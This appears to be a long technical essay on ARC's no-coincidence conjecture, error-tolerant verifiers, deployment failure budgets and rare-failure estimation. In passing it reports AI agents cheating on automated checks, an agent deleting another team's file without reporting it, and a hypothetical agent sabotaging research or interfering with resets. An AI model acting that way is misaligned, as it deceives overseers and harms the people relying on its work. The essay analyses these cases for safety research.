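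False acceptances are also easier to exploit. Whoever writes the explanation may want the verifier to accept it, and may be an AI system that is good at finding loopholes. Developers might also train networks until the verifier accepts them, which could favour networks it wrongly accepts. Neither problem arises with an errorless verifier, because it never accepts a false claim.

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar choice in training AI models to check step-by-step reasoning. Its method keeps the learned verifier sound but lets it reject some valid reasoning. When the verifier comes from a finite set of candidates, doubling the number of training examples halves the bound on the share of valid reasoning it rejects.

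The first argument for ARC's choice is that an errorless verifier might accept very little. If it accepts only proofs, it will reject every true claim that has a good informal explanation but no short proof. ARC expects there to be many such claims about neural networks, as there are in number theory. The safe networks without short proofs of safety could also be the largest and most capable ones. There are so few of these that a verifier could fail on all of them and still certify 99% of safe networks. Developers would then have to choose between giving up their best systems and ignoring the verifier, and many would probably ignore it.

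ARC also has uses in mind that don't require certainty, where an explanation that is good evidence but not a proof could be valuable. One is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which means noticing when a network produces its usual behaviour for an unusual reason. Another is *tail risk estimation*, which means estimating the probability of very rare and harmful outputs.

The better choice depends largely on what the developer does when the verifier does not accept. If the developer would hold a dangerous system back, an errorless verifier seems clearly preferable. If the developer would deploy it anyway, a fallible explanation is better than none, as long as nobody treats it as a guarantee.

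### Turning wrong answers into "don't know"

Ideally, one could build an error-prone algorithm first and then convert it into an errorless one. *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity* (Hirahara and Santhanam, 2022) studies when this is possible. One route uses an *instance checker*, an algorithm that tries to answer a question by consulting an untrusted program. If the program is always right, the checker must give the correct answer with probability at least 3/4. If the program is faulty, even if it was designed to mislead, the checker must either give the correct answer or say "don't know" with probability at least 3/4. Repeating the check can bring both probabilities as close to 1 as needed.

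An error-prone algorithm is right only most of the time, so turning its wrong answers into "don't know" requires it to be accurate enough to answer all of the checker's questions without a mistake. If the checker asks up to q questions and the target failure rate is ε, the proof allows the algorithm an error rate of ε/(2q) on the kind of questions the checker asks. With 1,000 questions and a target of 1%, the algorithm can be wrong on only one question in 200,000, a rate 2,000 times smaller than the target.

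Whether NP-complete problems have instance checkers is a long-standing question that was still open in 2022. Hirahara and Santhanam show that one can convert error-prone algorithms for NP into errorless ones exactly when NP-complete problems have an average-case version of an instance checker. Their result covers methods that fix all their questions before seeing any answers and that may use a short advice string for each input length. They also prove that every NP-complete problem has a weaker checker, but it doesn't solve the problem here because it may give unmarked wrong answers on a small share of instances.

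For some easier classes of problem, the conversion provably works without any assumptions. One result concerns P, the class of quickly solvable problems, and NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of very small depth can solve, which amounts to extremely fast parallel computation. If NC¹ algorithms can solve every problem in P with rare wrong answers, on instances drawn from distributions that NC¹ circuits can generate, then they can also do so with rare "don't knows" and no wrong answers. The new algorithm uses the error-prone one to produce a complete record of the slower computation that solves the problem. Each step of the record depends on only a few nearby entries, so a shallow circuit can check all the steps at once. If every step is correct, the answer must be right, and the algorithm returns it; otherwise it answers "don't know".

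The same method works for the class UP ∩ coUP, in which every instance has exactly one valid certificate, which shows whether the answer is "yes" or "no". An example is deciding whether an integer has an odd number of prime factors, where the certificate is the list of those factors. Anyone can check that the factors are prime and multiply to the integer, and there is only one such list.

The method fails for NP because a "no" answer may have no short certificate. When an algorithm reports that no input makes a network misbehave, for example, there may be no short proof to check. These theorems also concern algorithms that work without an explanation. An explanation that allowed a complete check would be a proof, so requiring one leads back to the problem that a short proof may not exist.

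### Proof systems that accept a few false theorems

ARC describes its weakening of NP = coNP as new to its knowledge, but a very similar idea is older. Hirsch and Itsykson (2009), in *On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures, with application to proof complexity*, introduced *heuristic proof systems*, which have proofs of all true theorems and of a few false ones. Hirsch, Itsykson and colleagues (2010), in *On optimal heuristic randomized semidecision procedures*, developed the idea further. Their verifier Π reads a statement x, a proposed proof w and a number d that sets the permitted error. Its running time is polynomial in d and the lengths of x and w, and it satisfies:

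- For every theorem x and every d, there is a w that Π accepts with probability at least 1/2.
- Pr over non-theorems x [ some w makes Π accept with probability at least 1/8 ] < 1/d

If the theorems are the statements "C satisfies P", the non-theorems are drawn from random circuits that violate P, and d = 100, then the definition of a heuristic proof system becomes almost exactly ARC's requirement. ARC's verifier uses no coin tosses, and its explanations must have polynomial length. ARC also counts errors over all random circuits, although Hilton is happy to count only those that violate P. In a heuristic proof system, d is adjustable, so the same system must work for an error of one in a hundred or one in a million, with more running time allowed for the smaller error.

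The general form of ARC's weakening therefore isn't new. ARC contributes a particular problem and a reason to believe that it has short explanations. By contrast, Hirsch and colleagues in 2010 listed an open task of finding a natural conjecture that would imply that some problems have *no* heuristic proof system with short proofs.

Their main result is an optimal *heuristic acceptor*, an algorithm that must accept every theorem without reading a proof and may also accept a few non-theorems. Optimal means that no other acceptor for the same problem is more than polynomially faster on any theorem. Many researchers suspect that no such optimal algorithm exists if it may make no errors.

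The optimal acceptor runs many candidate programs side by side. When one of them accepts the statement, the acceptor tests that program on randomly drawn non-theorems and uses its answer only if the program rarely accepts them. For a statement of n bits, the test uses 2n³d³ samples. With n = 100 and d = 100 that is two trillion, so the construction is far from practical. Halving the permitted error doubles d, which multiplies the number of samples by eight.

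This kind of test does not carry over to verifiers that read explanations. Such a verifier errs on a false claim if *any* explanation makes it accept the claim, and testing a few explanations reveals little about the rest. So even someone who can generate unlimited false claims may be unable to measure how often the verifier wrongly accepts them. They would need a mathematical argument, or at least a serious attempt to find explanations that fool the verifier. Hirsch and colleagues left open whether an optimal heuristic proof system exists in general, though they found one among systems whose proofs an algorithm can find efficiently.

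Allowing false acceptances doesn't make every problem easy either. Hirsch and colleagues show this with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a random string of n bits into n + 1 bits that no efficient test can tell from random. Their example is the claim that a given string is *not* an output of the generator. This claim is true for at least half of all strings of n + 1 bits, and anyone can produce false examples by running the generator. A fast heuristic acceptor would accept all the true claims and few of the false ones, so it could tell the generator's outputs from random strings, which no efficient test can do. More generally, they prove that problems without fast heuristic acceptors exist if and only if there is a certain kind of *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that such functions exist. If they do, some problems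 have no fast acceptor that works alone, but true claims in those problems may still have short explanations.

### Models that prove their answers

Self-proving models apply the errorless standard to a model's individual answers. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) introduces them because average accuracy guarantees nothing about any particular input. A self-proving model learns to give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier that it is correct, through an *interactive proof*, in which the verifier may ask questions before deciding. The model only has to succeed with high probability over random inputs, but the verifier must reject wrong answers on *every* input, from any model, except with a small probability that comes from its own coin tosses.

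Their test case was a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. These answers have a neat proof. To show that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, for example, one can point out that 6 divides both numbers and that

(−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so it must divide 6 and cannot be larger than 6. A model that wrongly answered 3 could not find whole numbers to complete such an equation, because every combination of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

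The model can learn to write proofs from examples of successful exchanges with the verifier, or by reinforcement learning with the verifier's decisions as feedback. According to Paper Notes' summary of *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, the verifier accepted the model's proofs 96% of the time after training on annotated examples. In the other 4% of cases, users would know they had no proof and could work out the answer another way.

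Self-proving models protect against wrong answers without requiring anyone to understand the model, but only for questions whose answers a verifier can check. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that they depend on a hand-designed verifier, whereas its own method trains the verifier too. Nobody knows how to write a verifier by hand for a question like "is this plan safe?". A self-proving model also proves one answer at a time, so its successes on random inputs don't establish that it will behave well on every input.

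*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) tries to cover questions that depend on human judgement. It considers long computations that repeatedly consult an outside source, such as a person, whose answers take a lot of work to check. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had shown that efficient interactive proofs cannot exist for all such computations, because the result may depend on every answer. The new method works for computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the answers change, since the verifier can then check a random sample. Suppose a computation uses a million human judgements and can tolerate errors in 1% of them. If more than 1% are false, checking 500 at random will reveal at least one false judgement more than 99% of the time. One way to make a computation this robust is to ask several people the same question and take the majority answer.

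*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the verifier carries out every check perfectly, and studies a human who sometimes makes mistakes when reviewing a language model's answer. The reviewer can accept bad answers as well as reject good ones, so the analysis treats false acceptance separately from the verification of true claims.

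## Working out how much error a deployment can bear

How much error a deployment can tolerate depends on how often people will run the network and how much damage one failure can do. The input error p is the share of inputs on which an accepted network may misbehave, so the expected number of failures over N queries is at most N × p.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) states that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. With a billion queries a day and p = 10⁻⁶, one would expect up to 1,000 failures a day. That may be acceptable if a failure means giving the wrong opening hours for a shop, but not if it means giving usable instructions for a chemical weapon.

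When a single failure would be unacceptable, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one. If failures are independent, this is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

If a deployment handles a billion queries and each fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure stays below 1% only if p is below about 10⁻¹¹, which is 100,000 times stricter than 10⁻⁶. Even if failures are not independent, the chance of at least one in N queries is at most Np, so setting p = 0.01/N always keeps that chance at or below 1%.

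The calculation has to use the same unit throughout. If an AI agent takes 200 actions to complete a task, a p of 10⁻⁶ per action allows failures in up to one in 5,000 tasks.

### What testing alone can establish

The simplest way to check that a network meets a given p is to run it on random inputs from the deployment distribution and look for failures. Suppose the true failure rate is p or higher. Each trial then goes well with probability at most 1 − p, so the chance that m independent trials all go well is at most

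(1 − p)^m ≤ e^(−pm)

Testers who want confidence 1 − η need this to be no more than η, which requires

m ≥ ln(1/η) / p

For 95% confidence, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3.0, so showing that p is below 10⁻⁶ takes about three million trials without a failure. At 99% confidence it takes 4.6 million. If the testers allow one failure, they need about 4.7 million trials for 95% confidence.

| Use | Requirement | Permitted p | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
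|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 queries | At most a 1% chance of any failure | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| A billion queries | At most 1,000 expected failures | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| A billion queries | At most one expected failure | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |
| A billion queries | At most a 1% chance of any failure | 10⁻¹¹ | 300 billion |

Confirming that the chance of any failure is below 1% takes 300 times as many test queries as the deployment will handle, whatever its size. Testing on that scale is rarely practical. That is a large part of the appeal of a verifier that reads an explanation, since an explanation might justify a claim about untested inputs.

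Testers also have to recognise failures. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a monitor catches only half of all failures, testers need twice as many clean trials.

### When deployment differs from the test

All of these figures assume that deployment inputs come from the same distribution as test inputs. If they don't, but no input is more than k times as likely in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most k times the failure rate in the test.

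To prove this, let B be the set of inputs on which the network fails, and write T(x) and D(x) for the probabilities of an input x in the test and in deployment. Since D(x) ≤ k × T(x) for every x,

D(B) = Σ D(x) ≤ k × Σ T(x) = k × T(B)

where both sums run over the inputs in B. Complexity theorists say that T *dominates* D. Bogdanov and Trevisan include this condition in their definition of a reduction between average-case problems, which is due to Levin. They let k grow polynomially with the size of the input. The condition ensures that inputs an algorithm handles badly remain rare when someone translates one problem into the other.

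For example, suppose that medical questions make up 1% of a test and 20% of deployment traffic, and that the mix of questions within each topic stays the same. Then k is 20, and a test failure rate of 10⁻⁶ becomes at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ in deployment. The rate reaches that limit if all the failures are on medical questions, and falls slightly if they are all on other topics.

If an attacker sends the same query every time, and that query had probability q in the test, then k is 1/q and the bound is p/q. If q is no greater than p, the bound is at least 1 and guarantees nothing.

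Some deployment inputs may never occur in the test, in which case no k is large enough. If such inputs make up a share δ of deployment traffic, the bound becomes kp + δ. With p = 10⁻¹¹, a new kind of query that makes up one millionth of the traffic raises the bound to about 10⁻⁶. Very small values of p are therefore hard to use, because few developers could know their traffic precisely enough to support a claim of 10⁻¹¹.

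AI agents working in teams are an example of such a change. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study cheating to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated. A test of agents working alone never includes a teammate's cheat, so its failure rate is not an upper bound on a team's failure rate.

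### Why a guarantee over random circuits says little about trained networks

The domination rule also applies to the instance error ε, the share of networks that the verifier V gets wrong. Suppose a developer draws 2ᵇ random circuits and keeps the one that performs best, which is b bits of selection. The chance of choosing a particular circuit C is at most the chance that C is among those drawn, which is at most 2ᵇ times its probability in a single draw. The rule therefore applies with k = 2ᵇ, and V is wrong about the chosen circuit with probability at most 2ᵇ × ε.

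With ARC's ε of 1%, seven bits of selection are enough to make this bound useless, because 2⁷ × 1% is 128%. Choosing the best of 128 random circuits could, in the worst case, produce a circuit that V always gets wrong.

Training selects far more strongly than this. Suppose a network has to sort 1,000 images into two classes, and a random network gets each image right with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Only one random network in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would get them all right, so choosing such a network takes 1,000 bits of selection. To keep V's error below 1% after that much selection, ε over random networks would have to be about 10⁻³⁰³. Real random networks do not guess independently, so the exact figure means little, but any realistic amount of training would use up an allowance of 1%.

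The factor of 2ᵇ is an upper limit. If good performance is unrelated to V's mistakes, selection leaves the error at ε. But V's mistakes tend to occur on structured circuits, so it would be unwise to assume the two are unrelated for trained networks.

If a developer keeps training unsafe networks until V accepts one, and V wrongly accepts each with probability 1%, the chance that V accepts one within 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Even without repeated attempts, the share of accepted networks that are unsafe can be much larger than ε. If V accepts 5% of all networks, and 1% of all networks are unsafe but accepted, then one in five accepted networks is unsafe.

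A more useful standard would define ε over networks trained by one fixed procedure with different random starting weights. Picking the best of 1,000 training runs is then only about ten bits of selection, so an ε of 10⁻⁵ keeps the error on the chosen network to about 1%. But measuring such an ε by sampling would be very expensive. The formula for clean trials calls for about 300 trained networks for an ε of 1%, and 300,000 for 10⁻⁵. Each trial would also have to rule out every misleading explanation.

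The chance of any failure is at most the sum of the two kinds of error, which is the chance that the certificate is false plus Np. A developer who can accept a total risk of 1% over a billion queries might allow a 0.5% chance of a false certificate and a p of 5 × 10⁻¹². The two risks differ because a false certificate affects every copy of the network at once. It usually causes no failures, but it may cause a great many when it does.

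### Recoverable errors and catastrophes

Paul Christiano calls a setting *low-stakes* if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) expresses his definition using ρ, the most damage a single bad decision can do, and the delay L, the number of decisions a system makes before its developers can retrain it on the results. The setting is low-stakes if ρ × L is small compared with the total value at stake. If a bad decision costs at most $100 and the developers retrain every 10,000 decisions, a sudden change in behaviour can cost at most $1 million before they correct it.

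With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions grows roughly like ρL√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. If training still leaves the system wrong in a share p of cases, this adds a loss of up to about ρpT, whose average per decision does not shrink. With p = 1% and ρ = $100, the added loss is up to $1 per decision for as long as the system runs. Many businesses could tolerate that, but many small losses could still add up to a disaster, especially if nobody notices them.

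The same system can cause both small and large harms. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports in which users describe AI agents misbehaving. An AI classifier rated 40.7% as causing no real damage, 38.1% as causing a recoverable loss, 17.1% as costly to recover from, and 3.4% as causing irreversible or critical harm. People choose what to report, so these shares may be far from those among all failures. But if 3.4% of all failures caused irreversible or critical harm, a standard that allowed 1,000 failures a day would allow 34 of that kind, so it seems better to set a separate p for each level of harm.

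Buhl and colleagues show how an error rate might fit into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Their hypothetical system is an AI agent that does research in an isolated datacentre. Its developers reset the datacentre after each run and train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides which one wins. The safety case is that debate keeps the agent's error rate low, that sabotaging the research would take at least Z bad actions in one run, and that the agent will not make that many errors. Since nobody knows where the training signal fails, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible.

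Suppose, for instance, that a run consists of 10,000 actions and that p is 10⁻⁴, so the expected number of bad actions is one. If errors are independent, the chance of at least Z bad actions in a run is:

- 63% for Z = 1
- 8% for Z = 3
- about one in nine million for Z = 10

Sabotage that requires ten bad actions instead of one is almost impossible if errors are independent, but this result depends heavily on that assumption. An agent deliberately sabotaging research might save its errors for the same run. If it took ten bad actions in one run out of ten and none in the others, its average error rate would still be 10⁻⁴, and it would succeed 10% of the time. In general, the chance of at least Z bad actions among n is at most np/Z, whatever the pattern of errors. To bring this bound down to 1% in the example, p would have to be 10⁻⁵.

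Errors can also cluster without any plan. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A safety case that multiplies small probabilities needs evidence that the errors are independent. Buhl and colleagues rely partly on resetting the datacentre to stop errors accumulating across runs, but acknowledge that an agent might interfere with the reset.

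In a *high-stakes* setting, one or a few bad actions are enough to cause a catastrophe. Retraining no longer helps, because the harm comes before the correction, and Buhl and colleagues say that two of the four main claims in their safety case then fail. They expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be low-stakes. They hope that people are less likely to overlook severe errors than minor ones, which would leave mostly harmless errors after training, but they are far from confident. Until there is evidence for this, a high-stakes use needs a p of about 0.01/N or less, or safeguards that raise Z.

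*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of safety cases for AI alignment, objects that developers tend to produce them after development to justify deployment. It argues that a safety case should instead guide how developers reduce hazards throughout a system's life. For an error tolerance, this would mean choosing N, Z and p before training and revising them as usage grows, because a p that was adequate for a million queries a day allows a thousand times as many failures at a billion.

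### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Plain testing needs so many trials that researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate of rare failures from smaller samples. Jones and colleagues make use of the partial randomness in a language model's answers. A query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one when it is sent again, and the chance that it gets a harmful answer is its *elicitation probability*. A test query can therefore provide information about risk even if it never produces a failure.

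Jones and colleagues base their forecast on how the worst queries get worse as the sample grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. They found that −log Q(n) tends to follow a power law in n, so it shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that Q(100) is 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. Two more steps bring it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecast for Q(100,000) is 10^(−1.78), or about one in 60. The worst query in a deployment of 100,000 would therefore fail regularly, even though the worst in a test of 1,000 would seem quite safe.

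Jones and colleagues tested the method on generated queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Someone relying on such a forecast would want it to be at least ten times below the tolerance, and even that margin would sometimes be too small. The method fits its line to only the ten highest elicitation probabilities, so an unusual sample can skew the forecast. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test and assumed that the kinds of query stayed the same.

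Other methods make failures more common during the test, then correct for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to create a similar but less safe model. If the less safe model gives a particular harmful answer 200 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as 1/200 of a failure. This technique is called *importance sampling*. When the failure rate is around 10⁻⁴, 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no failures, but importance sampling can estimate the rate with 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain sampling needs.

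Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original produces. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the few such failures in the sample get enormous weights, which can make the estimate very unstable. If the sample contains none, the estimate will be too low, with no sign that anything is missing. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reduces the problem by mixing in samples from the original distribution. If these make up a tenth of the total, no case is more than ten times as likely in the original as in the mixture, so by the domination rule no weight can exceed ten.

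Other methods don't need a second model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but regularly shift sampling towards half-finished answers that seem more likely to end in failure. *SCARCE* (2026) builds on subset simulation, which reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. If one sample in ten passes each stage, five stages lead to an event with probability 10⁻⁵. *SCARCE* estimates that measuring such a probability takes roughly 100,000 samples, compared with ten million for plain sampling.

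These savings are useful, but a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ is still a million times higher than the 10⁻¹¹ needed to make any failure unlikely in a billion queries. Methods for finding rare failures are also at an early stage. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that generate examples of a chosen rare behaviour, found that no earlier training method beat a simple baseline that collects real examples by repeated sampling and then trains the model on them. That baseline is of little use when the behaviour is too rare to have appeared even once. Any average-case test can also miss failures that someone has deliberately placed on inputs the test is unlikely to include.

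### How measured failure rates compare

Current AI agents fail far more often than most of these tolerances allow. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In early December 2026, averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of all the models tested and that the highest rate was 62.8%.

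At 0.8%, a million runs would include about 8,000 with cheating, compared with one at a p of 10⁻⁶. A user who could accept only a 1% chance of any cheating could run the best of these agents only once. But 0.8% may be tolerable if someone reviews the work and can undo the damage. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it. The other team could recover the file only if it had a copy.

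The measurements are also imprecise. Faisal reports a rate of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Each variant of a scenario ran five times, and at that rate 25 scenarios would make 125 runs. Even a perfect score on 125 independent runs would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 2.4%. Repeating a scenario is also less informative than trying a new one, because an agent may cheat every time in one situation and never in another.

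Gray Swan's scenarios probably offer more opportunities to cheat than an average day's work, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. But a rate 100 times lower would still be 80 times as high as 10⁻⁶.

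## Reducing the share of networks wrongly accepted

ARC's conjecture lets a verifier accept false claims about 1% of random circuits, and choosing the best of 128 random circuits could use up that allowance. A stricter standard would replace the conjecture's 99% with 1 − ε, where ε is much smaller than 1%. Here ε is the share of random circuits violating P that V wrongly accepts. Circuits that satisfy P are excluded because V must accept them all.

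Nobody has proved how V's running time has to grow as ε shrinks. Eric Neyman, an ARC researcher who works on the conjecture, has made two guesses. One is that V could run in polynomial time even when ε is exponentially small in n. The other is that any fixed ε is achievable, but the length of π or V's running time depends on ε, perhaps exponentially in 1/ε. Neyman's intuition is that when ε is 1%, V can accept almost any circuit that π shows to be non-random. As ε shrinks, V can accept fewer circuits for that reason alone, and has to check more carefully whether their non-random features could make P true.

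### Checking a second circuit

De Bona's post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* describes how to lower ε, starting from any verifier V₀ that meets ARC's requirement. Let F₀ be the set of circuits that V₀ wrongly accepts.

F₀ is in NP, because a short proof that a circuit is in F₀ consists of an input on which the circuit violates P and an explanation that makes V₀ accept the circuit. Deciding whether a circuit violates P is NP-complete, because deciding whether it satisfies P is coNP-complete. So there is a fast reduction f₀ that turns every circuit C into a circuit f₀(C) that violates P exactly when C is in F₀.

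The new verifier V₁ asks for two explanations. It accepts C only if V₀ accepts C with the first explanation and f₀(C) with the second. There are three cases:

- If C satisfies P, it is not in F₀, so f₀(C) also satisfies P. Both circuits have working explanations, and V₁ can accept.
- If C violates P and no explanation makes V₀ accept it, V₁ rejects it too.
- If C is in F₀, then f₀(C) violates P. V₁ accepts C only if V₀ makes a second mistake, this time about f₀(C).

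V₁ therefore accepts every true claim and errs only where V₀ errs twice. The same step can be applied to V₁. The circuits that V₁ wrongly accepts form a smaller set F₁, which is also in NP, so there is a reduction f₁. V₂ accepts C only if V₁ accepts both C and f₁(C). This method starts with one circuit and generates the others from it, whereas the XOR lemma, a standard tool of hardness amplification, combines many independent instances.

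### Whether the second check catches anything

If V₀ is always wrong about f₀(C) when it is wrong about C, then V₁ is no better than V₀. De Bona rules this out with an assumption called *Reduction-Regularity*. It says that a single number δ, between 0 and 1, works for every NP problem L that contains only circuits violating P, and at most 1% of those. For each such L, some fast reduction f from L to the problem "does this circuit violate P?" must satisfy

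Pr over random C [ f(C) is outside L, given that f(C) violates P ] ≥ δ

If L is F₀, a circuit that violates P and lies outside L is one that V₀ rejects. The assumption then means that the second check catches at least a share δ of V₀'s mistakes. After m rounds,

ε ≤ 0.01 × (1 − δ)^m

With δ = 1/2, for example, seven rounds bring the error down from 1% to 0.0078%.

De Bona considers the assumption quite reasonable. One could build f₀ by translating membership in F₀ into a logical formula, then turning the formula into a circuit. This would probably remove the structure that had caused V₀ to err. Hilton replied that it wasn't clear why the assumption should be true.

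There are good reasons for doubt. At least 99% of random circuits C are outside F₀, and for each of these f₀(C) satisfies P, so V₀ must accept it. To catch its own mistakes, V₀ would have to pick out the few outputs that violate P, and ARC's requirement doesn't make it do so. For example, if f₀ ended with ARC's own reduction from circuit satisfiability, V₀ could accept every output without exceeding its 1% allowance, and the second check would reject nothing.

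Structure is also hard to remove. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, observe that formulas produced by translating practical problems tend to be highly compressible, because the original problems repeat the same patterns and the translation adds redundancy. Even if someone scrambled f₀(C) until it looked random, V₀ would still have to accept the scrambled circuit whenever the circuit satisfied P, probably with an explanation that undoes the scrambling. A similar explanation would exist when the circuit violates P, and it would let V₀ recover the structure that it accepts.

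Reduction-Regularity also implies that no verifier is the best possible, because for any verifier that meets ARC's requirement, there is another that keeps at most a share 1 − δ of its mistakes. De Bona does not spell out this consequence, which seems to conflict with ARC's view that V cannot avoid some mistakes about circuits with idle wires. If a verifier's only remaining mistakes were of this kind, another round could not remove a fixed share of them. But circuits with idle wires are extraordinarily rare, so this objection applies only when ε is already tiny.

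The assumption requires only that some suitable reduction exists, and the choice of reduction can depend on V₀. De Bona also notes that some rounds may fail, as long as infinitely many remove a share δ. But the share removed must not shrink too quickly. If successive rounds removed 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of the remaining mistakes, the error would never fall below about 0.29%. The assumption therefore seems plausible for a few rounds with a well-chosen reduction, but doubtful as a general law.

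### What each round costs

Suppose V₀ takes about Nᶜ steps on a circuit with N gates, including the time to read the explanation, and each reduction turns N gates into at most about N^γ. De Bona's appendix shows that each round then raises the bounds on running time and explanation length to the power γ. After m rounds the running time is about

N^(c × γᵐ)

With δ = 1/2, reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% takes seven rounds, because six reduce it only 64-fold. If the reductions take quadratic time, γ is 2 and the seven rounds multiply the exponent of the running time by 2⁷ = 128. A verifier that took N² steps would then take N²⁵⁶. For a circuit with 1,000 gates, that is an increase from a million steps to 10⁷⁶⁸.

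The result depends heavily on δ, which nobody knows:

| δ | Rounds from 1% to 0.01% | Growth of the exponent, if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 7 | 128 times |
| 0.1 | 44 | 18 trillion times |

The number of calls to V₀ also grows. Each verifier calls the previous one twice, so running V₇ takes 2⁷ = 128 calls to V₀. De Bona doesn't count these calls, and with quadratic reductions they hardly matter, because the call after all seven reductions takes nearly all the time. If the reductions instead took linear time and left the circuit's size unchanged, the number of calls would matter. With δ = 1/2, the running time would then double each time ε halved, making it proportional to 1/ε.

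Assuming a fixed γ is optimistic, as De Bona acknowledges in a footnote. The set F₁ consists of V₁'s mistakes, so f₁ has to encode a run of V₁, which takes longer than a run of V₀. The best known general method turns a check that takes t steps into a formula with about t log t variables and clauses, according to *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026). If we ignore the logarithm and the overhead of turning the formula into a reversible circuit, each reduction produces a circuit whose size is about the current verifier's running time. The next verifier has to run the current one on that circuit, which squares the exponent, so it grows from c to c², then c⁴, and reaches c¹²⁸ after seven rounds.

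The final exponent is about 3 × 10³⁸ if c is 2, 199,000 if c is 1.1, and 3.6 if c is 1.01. This estimate goes beyond De Bona's, and a reduction designed for the particular verifier might do much better. With the general method, though, seven rounds are practical only if V₀ runs in almost linear time.

An earlier draft of De Bona's post made the stronger assumption that V₀ itself would catch a share δ of the remaining mistakes in every round. Each round would then add one call to V₀ instead of doubling the number of calls. If all the reductions were equally fast, the running time would grow only in proportion to log(1/ε). Neyman replied with a short argument that this would prove far more than De Bona intended.

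### Why the cost cannot grow too slowly

There are finitely many circuits of each size. For n = 16, ARC's distribution contains about 10²⁷⁹⁰⁷, all equally likely. If ε is less than one over that number, wrongly accepting even one circuit would exceed it, so V can't wrongly accept any.

Although such an ε is extremely small, log(1/ε) grows only roughly like n³ log n. For n = 16, log₂(1/ε) would be about 92,700. If V's running time were polynomial in n and log(1/ε), V could reach this ε in polynomial time. It would then be a perfect verifier, and NP would equal coNP. Neyman thinks the conjecture is unlikely to be equivalent to NP = coNP in a way that is fairly easy to show, which counts against the stronger assumption in De Bona's draft.

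Neyman's argument doesn't mention that V would be perfect only on circuits that ARC's distribution can produce, which have exactly n² layers. This is enough, because any reversible circuit can be padded to that shape. One adds wires that pass straight through until n² is at least the number of gates, then fills the gaps with gates that do nothing. If a third of the new wires join the block that has to end in zeros, the larger circuit satisfies P exactly when the original does.

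The argument also requires one verifier that takes ε as an input. De Bona's amplified conjecture is only that a verifier exists for each ε, and these verifiers could be unrelated programs. Since the ε that rules out all mistakes depends on n, each n might need a different program. If the programs have polynomial length, they can serve as *advice*, a fixed text that a verifier can use for all instances of a given size. Every problem in coNP would then have short proofs that a fast verifier could check with the help of advice (coNP ⊆ NP/poly).

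This is weaker than NP = coNP but almost as hard to believe. It is equivalent to NP ⊆ coNP/poly, which, as Hemaspaandra and Williams describe, would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to a class near its bottom called S₂^NP. The hierarchy is an infinite sequence of classes built on top of NP and coNP. Nothing would follow if the programs could be arbitrarily long, because a program could then contain a table of answers.

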